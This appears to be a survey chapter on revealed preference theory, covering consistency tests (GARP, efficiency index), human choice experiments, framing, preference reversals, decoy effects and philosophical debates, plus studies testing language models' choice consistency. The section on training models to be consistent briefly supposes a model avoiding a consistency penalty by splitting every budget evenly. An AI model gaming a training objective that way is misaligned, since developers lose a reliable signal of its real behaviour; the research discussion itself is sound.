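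The efficiency index fails to detect the GARP violation in the last row. B is revealed at least as good as A in the second week, and A is revealed strictly better than B in the first. But the tie disappears at any *e* below 1, so the index is 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that the money pump index avoids this flaw because it is positive exactly when GARP fails, though it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. Andrews also proves that ties almost never arise if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, so an experiment designed this way can use the efficiency index safely.

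### Comparing scores with random choice

Even a shopper with no preferences can easily reach an efficiency index as high as 0.98. If she picks random points on the two original budget lines, she passes GARP eight times in nine, which gives her an index of 1. When she fails, her index falls between 0.5 and 1 and averages 5/6. Her overall average is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 5/6, or about 0.98.

Bronars proposed a way to check for this problem in 1987. The experimenter simulates many people who choose at random from the same budgets as the real subjects, and calculates the share who violate GARP, which is the power of the test. The power is only one in nine for the two rice and beans budgets, but it rises quickly as the experimenter adds budgets that cross. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the simulation for 25 budgets with random prices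 and found that 99.9% of the random choosers violated GARP.

Uniformly random choice is a weak benchmark, since even a careless person rarely spreads her choices evenly along a budget line. In 2002, Andreoni and Miller used a more demanding one, building artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real people had made on that budget. If the artificial subjects fail the consistency test and the real people pass, each person's choices must fit together in a way that a mixture of different people's choices does not.

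### Budget experiments with people

In the largest human experiment described here, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014, *Who Is (More) Rational?*) had 1,182 adults make 25 decisions each online. The adults came from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each decision, the subject divided points between a blue account and a red account by clicking on a budget line, which showed how many points in one account she had to give up for more in the other. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and she received the points in it. At the end, the experimenters paid her for one of the 25 rounds at a quarter of a euro per point.

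The Dutch panel's average efficiency index was 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though they made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Within the Dutch panel, older people averaged 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes averaged 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes. In a 2011 draft, Choi and colleagues compared their subjects with simulated people who had consistent preferences but made small random errors, and concluded that such errors could account for many of the violations.

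Choi and colleagues then tested whether people who made more consistent choices with points were also wealthier. In 517 households, they compared wealth with the consistency score of the person who managed the finances. After they controlled for income, education, occupation and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. The estimate hardly changed when they added controls for past income, risk tolerance, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. They conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions.

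This is reasonable evidence that the score measures something beyond the experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The sample was small, households reported their own wealth, and the result was only marginally significant when the researchers used euros instead of percentages. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who manage a lot of money may become better at a task that resembles investing.

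In a 2001 study, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave children a similar test, with choices between bundles of snacks and drinks. They found that eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as undergraduates, while seven-year-olds were less consistent. Such comparisons between groups are safer than conclusions about one person. Aguiar and Kashaev cite a 2022 study in which Nitsch and colleagues found that a person's efficiency index depends heavily on how it is measured.

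### Perfect scores from simple rules

A subject who puts all her points in the blue account every time has an efficiency index of 1, because her choices maximise the number of blue points. But the red and blue accounts are equally likely to pay out. Whenever red points are cheaper, she could have more points with the same chance of winning them, so her choices are hard to justify.

To detect such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision, with the prices and the chosen amounts swapped between the accounts. Someone who cares only about money should be consistent across the originals and the copies, since the colours don't affect what she can win. With the copies included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. However, this stricter score did not improve predictions of wealth beyond what the ordinary score already provided.

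Adding the mirror images does not detect every simple rule. If a subject always buys the same number of points in each account, her choices fit someone so averse to risk that she cares only about the worse outcome. If she always spends half her budget on each account, her choices maximise the product of the two amounts. Either way her index is 1, with or without the mirror images. She may have these preferences, or she may have found the task tedious and used a rule to avoid thinking about it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people who use simple rules to cope with a complicated task can satisfy GARP without revealing their true preferences.

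### Language models in the same tests

Chen and colleagues gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at prices that changed from task to task. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran 25 tasks for each pair and repeated the set 100 times.

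The model's average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999 in all four domains. The researchers also randomly assigned 347 people to the same tasks or one of two variants. Among those who did the same tasks, the averages were between 0.963 and 0.985. Nearly all random choosers fail this test, so chance cannot explain the model's scores.

A simple rule might explain them, though. A model that replied "50 points each" to every question would score 1 whatever the goods were. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its price rose, but an even split would pass that check too, because 50 points buy less of a more expensive good. The utility functions they fitted show that GPT-3.5 did not split the points evenly but put more of them into the cheaper good. However, it did so in almost the same way in every domain.

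One parameter of the fitted function was the weight on the first good relative to the second or, in the risk domain, the weight on the better outcome. For GPT-3.5, this weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains. People put a weight of 0.74 on their own money against a stranger's, and 0.58 on meat against tomatoes. The parameter for how strongly choices responded to prices also stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5, but ranged from 0.33 to 0.98 for people. GPT-3.5 therefore shared money with a stranger much as it divided points between meat and tomatoes, which looks more like one rule for allocating points than four sets of preferences.

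The high scores also depended on how the researchers presented the choices. When they stated how many points one unit cost, instead of how many units one point bought, the averages fell to 0.90 for risk, 0.88 for time, 0.89 for food and 0.70 for sharing money. When they offered 11 options from each budget line instead of letting the model choose any division, the averages were between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50". That could only be part of the explanation, because a model that always answered "50-50" would have scored 1.

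Seror applied the method to moral questions. In October 2024, he asked 39 language models how far they agreed with five statements, on a scale from 0 to 5. One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society. After one unrestricted round, each model went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick from a list of 100 sets of answers. Seror built trade-offs into the lists by setting a budget that agreement used up. In one round, for example, agreeing one point more with the first statement used up as much of the budget as agreeing one point more with two of the others. In other rounds, disagreement used up the budget instead, because the highest number is not always the best answer to a moral question.

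Even a perfectly consistent model could fail a strict pass-or-fail test, because each list was a random sample and might omit the answers that the model ranked highest. Seror instead compared each model's efficiency index with the indices of 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same lists. Two models scored higher than at least 99% of the random records, seven higher than at least 95%, and nine higher than at least 90%.

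If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached the 95% mark by luck, so some of the seven were probably following a pattern. The test could not rule out random choice for the 30 models that did not reach even the 90% mark. Some of these always picked the first option, which amounts to random choice when the order of the list is random. One model's answer included a note that the selection was random because the model had no personal preferences.

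The seven models may have followed a simple pattern. Their estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale at 2.5. A model that always chose the most neutral set of answers would produce this result and would also be consistent. Seror warns that consistent answers may only reflect how people write about morality in the training data.

Asking a model to play a role can also change its score. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found much lower compliance with GARP when the prompt assigned the model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. But GPT-3.5's scores barely changed when Chen and colleagues told it to answer as an elderly person or a young child. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, because an economist and a biotechnologist need not make the same choices.

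Later work has tested other consistency conditions. Tak and colleagues (2026) found, according to Andrews, that language models often violate the axioms of expected utility, but less often when they generate more reasoning before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies six checks, including transitivity, to the scores that models give to option labels before the scores are converted to probabilities. It finds a clear difference between how coherently models treat the economic content of a choice and how far they ignore irrelevant features.

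### Training models to be consistent

Andrews argues that tests of language models should be much harder than those economists give people. Chen and colleagues used two goods, in which case any record that violates GARP contains two choices that contradict each other, so their test never had to detect a longer cycle. People get tired after a few dozen choices, but a researcher can cheaply ask a model thousands of questions about many goods. She can also describe the same budget in several ways and treat the answers as one record, so that a model that changes its choice with the wording gets a lower score.

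Andrews also proposes using the score in training. A developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's answers, and add a penalty of 1 minus the efficiency index to the training loss. The developer would not need to supply correct answers, because GARP only compares the model's choices with each other. GARP is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to fit the choices, so a model whose answers satisfy it has passed every test of utility maximisation that those answers allow. Andrews has not yet tested the proposal. Aguiar and Kashaev worry that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it, and that the efficiency index may be too unreliable to use as a target.

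They put consistency into the training data instead. They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers and is not a language model. To train it further, they simulated 50,000 shoppers who each made 50 purchases of three goods. The program drew each purchase at random and redrew any that would have violated GARP. They then showed the model the first 35 choices of each of the 154 people in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues and had it predict the rest.

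The extra training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5 to 15 choices, even though most of these people violated GARP. At ten choices ahead, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. These figures compare the trained model with the original Chronos-2, which had probably seen few if any records of people spending a fixed budget. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how budgets work, which the model could also have learned from simulated shoppers who violated GARP.

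Neither kind of training determines what a model will prefer. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, so developers would need other methods to influence them. A model would incur no penalty for always keeping all the money or for always giving it all to the stranger. It could also avoid the penalty by learning to split every budget evenly, regardless of what the goods were.

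## When wording, order or extra options change the choice

A shopper can pass every consistency test on one set of questions and still choose differently when an experimenter asks about the same options in another way. Revealed preference theory assumes that she ranks the options themselves, so her ranking should stay the same when the experimenter rewords them, asks for a price instead of a choice, or adds an option she does not want. Psychologists have found that each of these changes can reverse people's choices.

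### Rewording the options

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. The best-known example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the first programme.

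Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although its outcome is the same as saving 200 of the 600 people.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show that any particular student was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72% minus 22%) would have switched from the sure programme to the gamble when the wording changed.

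Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point. The square root function has this shape, so it can serve as an illustration. In the first version the reference point is that everyone dies. Saving 200 people has a value of √200, or about 14, and the gamble has a value of ⅓ × √600, or about 8, so the sure programme is better. In the second version the reference point is that nobody dies. The sure programme then has a value of −√400 = −20, and the gamble −⅔ × √600, or about −16, so the gamble is better. (The full theory also lets people weight probabilities unevenly, which this calculation ignores.)

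The two versions arguably did not describe the same options, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might assume that some of them survive. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money avoid this problem. In one, 85 people considered a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. They had to choose in advance whether, if the game continued, they would get $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two gambles, because 25% of 80% is 20%, but only 42% chose the chance of $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

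Framing can also lead people to choose something that is worse for them whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. An observer who saw only these choices would infer that most people preferred the worse combination. But when another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

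The order of the options is also part of the description. Some language models in Seror's study of moral questions always picked the first option, so shuffling the options would have changed their choices.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If someone prefers one bet to another, she should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

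In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but usually put a higher price on the long shot. For every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, and the ratings were as high when they later reversed themselves as when they did not, so it is unlikely that they had been indifferent and picked at random.

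In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the price they would sell it for. In a third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. The experimenter asked for each choice and each price three times, reminded the students of their earlier answers, and invited them to change their minds. The table shows how often a choice conflicted with the later prices.

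| Experiment | Share of safer-bet choices where the long shot got the higher price | Share of long-shot choices where the safer bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary selling prices, 173 students | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary buying prices, 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices for real money, 14 students | 56% | 11% |

Most of the reversals went in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted, whereas careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions at similar rates. They think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more.

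Economists had reason to doubt these results, since most of the students had nothing at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect was not a problem for economics. They listed explanations that would have left economic theory intact, including weak incentives, indifference and students' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to control for them. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott reported that they were more common with real money, although that comparison depends on how reversals are measured.

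Experiments of this kind usually obtain prices with a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The owner of a bet names a selling price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays it. Asking more than the bet is worth to her can only make her miss good offers, and asking less can only make her accept bad ones, so she does best to ask exactly what it is worth to her. The subjects therefore had no strategic reason to overprice the long shots.

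In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lost money on average. The size of the effect depends on the conditions, however, and Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in a 1996 study.

A reversal might mean that the person's preferences form a cycle. Suppose she chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can test for a cycle by offering her each bet against $5 in cash. If she takes the long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet, her choices alone form a cycle. But if she takes the cash over the long shot, she has contradicted the price she gave, and her choices may fit a single ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference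 reversal* that reversals come mainly from a conflict between prices and choices, especially when people overprice long shots, and that cycles cannot adequately explain them. An observer who used only choices, or only prices, could therefore fit a utility function to a perfectly consistent record without discovering that the other method gives a different ranking.

### Asking language models what a person would pay

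Recommendation software increasingly relies on a language model to quantify what a user wants. The user describes her preferences in ordinary words, the model estimates how much she would pay for various items, and a program fits a utility function to the estimates. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates depend on how the program prompts the model. They studied the model's judgements about a person's preferences, not the model's own preferences.

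The queries came in two formats. An item query described one item without a price and asked for the most the person would pay. An offer-pair query described two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers. A positive answer means the second offer is better, since it could cost more and still be as good as the first.

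To compare the formats, Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer is the dollar value of the item minus its price. Suppose a model's answers to item queries are $300 for one flight and $420 for another, and the flights cost $220 and $360 (all figures are invented). The first offer leaves the traveller $80 better off and the second $60. The answer to the offer-pair query should be −$20, because the second flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match the first. If the answer is −$50, no single set of dollar values fits the answers in both formats. If it is +$10, the two formats also produce opposite rankings of the flights.

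The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of a person's preferences for each. One traveller, for example, mainly wanted a low fare, even if the flight was less convenient. Each description had its own group of questions, making nine groups. Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating every question 15 times, and collected 27,000 answers. Each question went to the model in a fresh prompt that didn't include its earlier answers.

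For each group, they averaged the repeated answers and found the dollar values, one per item, that best reproduced these averages. They measured the remaining disagreement by its root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. Even a consistent model would show some disagreement because its answers vary between repetitions, so they simulated 2,000 sets of answers that had the same random variation but came from a single utility function. They then checked how often the simulated disagreement was at least as large as the real disagreement. They set a threshold strict enough that a consistent model would have at most a 5% chance of failing in even one of the nine groups.

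All six models failed, five of them in all nine groups and Qwen 3.6 27B in four. The table gives the typical disagreement that remained after fitting the best possible dollar values, and also shows it as a percentage of the average offer price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
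| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Qwen failed in fewer groups than the others but was not more consistent. Its disagreement was the largest of the six for flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which would make a real disagreement harder to tell from chance.

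The conflict was clearest between the two formats. Ford and colleagues compared them directly on 48 pairs of offers and found a statistically significant difference for 42% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the model. Usually the format changed only the size of the difference between the offers. But each model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two formats in one to six of the pairs. A booking program could therefore pick a different flight for the same customer depending on which format its designer chose.

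The models' answers to offer-pair queries also conflicted with each other. If a model's answers imply that offer B is $30 better than offer A, and that C is $20 better than B, then C should be $50 better than A. Ford and colleagues checked 96 such sums for each model, and between 6% and 69% of them differed significantly from the direct answer, depending on the model. In a smaller test, they split a change in a single feature, such as floor area, into smaller and smaller steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between the sum and the direct answer grew from 8% of the average price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

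Some of the disagreement may come from the assumption about money rather than from the models. Subtracting the price from the value implies that a dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. This could affect the hotel results most, because those prices ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night. The assumption can't explain why sums of offer-pair answers failed to match direct ones, since they would match under any utility function in dollars if the answers measured differences in utility. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each format and did not put the questions to people. People often reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing, so the models may be at least as consistent as the customers they stand in for.

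### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Consistent prices can also mislead an observer, as Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They presented business students with six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product for that amount, and then named the most they would pay for it. The digits were irrelevant to the products' value but still influenced the students' offers, an effect called anchoring. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 from students in the bottom fifth.

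The prices still made sense relative to each other. Nearly every student offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. The first sum the researchers mentioned affected how much people demanded, but people consistently asked for more to listen for longer.

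Anchoring of this kind does not produce violations of GARP. A student who happens to start from a high number adjusts his other prices to match it, so his answers fit a utility function. If he had started from a low number, his answers would have fit a different one. Consistency therefore doesn't show that he had a preference between the keyboard and $30 before anyone asked. The evidence that he preferred the keyboard to the trackball is stronger, because that ranking was the same whatever the digits were. Ford and colleagues gave their models a harder test of consistency by using fresh prompts, because a model that can see its earlier answers could make later ones agree with them.

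It is still unclear how strong anchoring is. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

### Adding an option that hardly anyone wants

An experimenter can sometimes change a person's choice without altering the question or the original options. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two six-packs of beer. One costs 80 cents less, and the other scores 20 points higher for quality. The shop then adds a third beer that costs the same as the cheaper one but scores ten points lower for quality. This makes it a worse buy than the cheaper beer, though it still costs less than the higher-quality one. Almost nobody should buy it, so sales of the other two should stay the same or fall slightly.

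Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding a decoy, which resembles one option but is worse, attracts people to that option. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two features. In one comparison, 44% of students chose a particular car over its competitor. When the experimenters added a decoy that was worse than this car but not worse than its competitor, the share rose to 66%.

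This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Regularity is the counterpart of contraction for choices that vary, and most models of random choice imply it. Huber and colleagues also tested individuals by asking 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The effect was much smaller in this test, with 56% choosing the favoured option with the decoy and 53% without it, perhaps because students remembered and repeated their earlier choices.

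The decoy effect seems to depend on describing the options with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people learned about at least one feature without a number, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. They found no decoy effect in any of them. In other studies, they changed only how they presented the options. When they gave the chance of winning a bet as a percentage, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier bet from 14% to 28%. When they showed the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share hardly changed, from 24% to 26%. They also failed to replicate several earlier studies that reported the effect with more realistic products.

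Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has little practical importance for shoppers, who can usually see or try what they are buying. This conclusion may not apply to language models, which often receive options as lists of numbers, much like the descriptions that produced the effect in people.

### The last apple in the bowl

A choice that depends on the menu can still be reasonable. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. She takes one if the bowl contains two, but takes nothing if it contains only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple. Her choices violate contraction, since she takes an apple from the larger menu but refuses the same apple when the other one is gone.

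Sen gives another example in which the menu changes what the person believes. You might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you might go home instead, because you have learned something about him from the offer. Sen concludes that choices are consistent or inconsistent only in relation to something outside them, such as social rules or the person's aims and values.

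The guest's choices have the same pattern as the decoy effect. In both cases, someone takes an option from a larger menu but refuses it when an option she did not take is gone. Huber and colleagues mention a similar case, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish and so becomes willing to order the steak once the menu includes a pricier lobster. They set it aside because the diner follows a rule about the menu, whereas their decoys worked without one. A record of choices doesn't include the rule, so an observer who has only that record cannot tell the polite guest from the shopper who responds to a decoy.

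Defenders of the axioms reply that Sen has described the options wrongly. The guest is choosing among "taking the last apple", "taking an apple when another remains" and "taking nothing". She prefers taking an apple when another remains to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. On this description, she never refuses an option she chose before, and her choices satisfy contraction.

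The reply is convincing in her case, but it could explain away any inconsistent choice. We could say that a shopper who responds to a decoy is choosing "the cheaper beer next to a worse one", and that a student in the disease experiment is choosing "a programme described in terms of lives saved". Like counting "steak with tofu on the menu" as a separate dish, this makes the axioms impossible to violate.

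In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that an observer should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives somebody else of it, and it is rational to care about that. It is harder to see why it would be rational to like a beer more because a worse one is on the shelf.

Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle unless staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Broome holds that Maurice can treat these as different outcomes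 only if it is rational to care about the difference, so whether he violates the axioms depends on whether his fear of seeming a coward is a good reason to care.

This saves the axioms from being empty, but the observer now has to judge which preferences are rational before she can test whether a person's choices are. An economist therefore can't rely on choices alone. A more permissive rule would recognise any difference the person cares about, however odd, but the observer would then need evidence that he cares about it besides the choice she is trying to explain.

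Further choices can provide some of that evidence. If the guest is being polite, she should also leave the last biscuit, take an apple from a bowl of five, and take the last apple when she is at home by herself. An observer who settles on the description "taking the last apple" before looking at these cases could be wrong. The observer can never see the guest choose between taking a bowl's last apple and taking an apple while another remains, because no bowl offers both options. A preference for the second has to be inferred from her other choices.

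### A chooser that misreads the menu

An agent may also respond to a different menu from the one the observer has written down. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its example, a user asks an AI system for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The system interprets "economics" more broadly than she does and recommends a paper from a political science journal. In the model, the agent has a fixed ranking and always chooses the best option on the menu as it understands it, but the observer sees only the real menu and the choice.

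Suppose a waiter prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but has learned the words wrongly. He takes "tea" to mean coffee, "coffee" to mean water and "water" to mean tea. A customer asks him to choose for her and writes down which drink he brings. When she offers tea and coffee, he thinks the options are coffee and water, so he brings coffee. When she offers all three, he still thinks the options are all three drinks, so he brings tea. She would conclude that he prefers coffee to tea and also tea to coffee, which violates WARP, although his ranking never changed. When she offers coffee and water, he thinks the options are water and tea, so he brings tea, which she did not offer.

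She can work out the waiter's ranking if she also offers him menus with only one option. If she offers only tea and he brings coffee, she learns that he takes "tea" to mean coffee. Kops and Tsakas prove that this method recovers both the misreading and the ranking whenever the agent has only swapped the labels, as the waiter has.

For other misreadings, the observer may recover only part of the ranking. Kops and Tsakas assume that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the agent's understanding of it. If the agent picks coffee from one menu and tea from a larger menu that includes the first, it must have thought coffee was available both times, so it prefers tea. They prove that a record of choices from every menu fits some ranking and some misreading of this kind exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle. But if an agent always takes "decaf" to mean ordinary coffee,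 it never considers decaf, so the observer cannot learn from its choices where decaf belongs in its ranking. A user could agree with every recommendation from an AI system that misreads options this way and still have different preferences from it.

Misreadings of this kind cannot explain the decoy effect. Suppose a shopper takes the cheaper beer when it is the only one available, the better beer when both are available, and the cheaper beer again when the shop adds the decoy. Her first choice shows that she recognises the cheaper beer, so she must have noticed it when choosing between the two and preferred the better beer. Her last choice puts the cheaper beer above the better one, which completes a cycle. The polite guest fails the test in the same way if she would take the apple when it was the only option and she could not decline.

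Kops and Tsakas also consider dropping the assumption about larger menus, so that the agent may overlook almost anything as long as it picks something that is really on the menu. Its choices then reveal nothing about its ranking, because it may have noticed only the option it picked. Allowing unlimited misreading therefore makes the theory as empty as allowing unlimited redescription.

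## From what people choose to what they value

Suppose Joe, a cafeteria customer, takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and an apple when the apples are. He knows how both taste and how they affect his weight. An observer who wants to describe his preferences could decline to rank the two snacks, decide that one of the choices was a mistake, or conclude that a ranking of snacks misses what Joe cares about, and each of these views has defenders.

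### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

The economists Bernheim and Rangel give the most cautious answer in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008). They call option *x* unambiguously chosen over option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the other options are and however the choice is presented.

Add crisps to the counter, and suppose Joe makes these choices:

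| Menu | Apples at the front | Cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, cake, crisps | Apple | Cake |
| Apple, cake | Apple | Cake |
| Apple, crisps | Apple | Apple |
| Cake, crisps | Cake | Cake |

Joe never takes crisps when he could have an apple or cake, so apple P\* crisps and cake P\* crisps. He sometimes takes cake over an apple and sometimes an apple over cake, so P\* doesn't rank those two. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when a person has a consistent ranking within each frame, as Joe does, P\* ranks one option above another if and only if it is higher in every frame.

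P\* cannot form a cycle, even if the choices within a single frame make no sense. Suppose *x* P\* *y*, *y* P\* *z* and *z* P\* *x*, and the person is offered all three options. She can't choose *y* because *x* is available, she can't choose *z* because *y* is, and she can't choose *x* because *z* is. But she has to choose something, so the three comparisons cannot all hold.

The proof depends on the diner's choice from the three-option menu. If the only choices on record are soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, P\* does cycle. If the observer also sees her take soup from a menu of all three, soup is still unambiguously chosen over salad, and salad over pasta, but soup and pasta are now unranked, since she has taken each when the other was available. P\* is therefore not always transitive. The remaining rankings still imply that salad was never her best option when soup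 was on offer.

Because P\* is this cautious, it ranks fewer pairs of options as frames conflict more. Suppose the cafeteria sometimes puts the crisps at the front, and Joe then ranks crisps first, the apple second and cake last. He has now chosen each snack over each of the others at some time, so P\* ranks none of them. A new frame can remove comparisons but never add them. Or suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and up to $56 after a high one. P\* ranks the keyboard above any sum below $16 and below any sum above $56, but doesn't rank it against the sums in between. Bernheim and Rangel accept that counting every conceivable frame might produce so many conflicts that choices would be almost useless as a guide. They also prove that when the conflicts are small, P\* comes close to the ordinary ranking, so an economist who adopts it loses little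 if people are nearly consistent.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never ranks a chosen option below something else on the same menu. An observer could therefore rank more pairs only by overriding some of the person's choices.

All of this depends on separating the frame from the options. Broome tried to do this by asking which differences it is rational to care about. Bernheim and Rangel suggest a test that doesn't require that judgement, which is to ask what would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The hour when Joe chooses and the number he saw beforehand concern the act of choosing, so they belong to the frame.

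The test gives an odd result for Sen's polite guest, who won't take the last apple. If her host put it on her plate, she would not have been rude, so the rudeness comes from the act of choosing. Her choices then conflict, and P\* leaves having an apple and having none unranked, although anyone who knew her manners could say that she wanted the apple.

A person's choices can also agree across frames and still be mistaken, if she has the same false belief in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an observer to delete choices when there is outside evidence that the person misperceived her options. The evidence can come from psychology, from brain scans, or from asking the person what she knew. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Stepping out doesn't show that they prefer being hit by a car, because they didn't know one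 was coming. Deleting choices can only add rankings to P\*, so an observer may be tempted to keep deleting until the ranking is complete.

### Reconstructing the choice without the mistakes

Economists who give in to that temptation practise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat conflicting choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (changes in presentation that steer people without removing any option), describe the errors as choices that people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The purified preferences are supposed to be the person's own, so a cafeteria manager who satisfies them can claim to be helping Joe by Joe's own standards.

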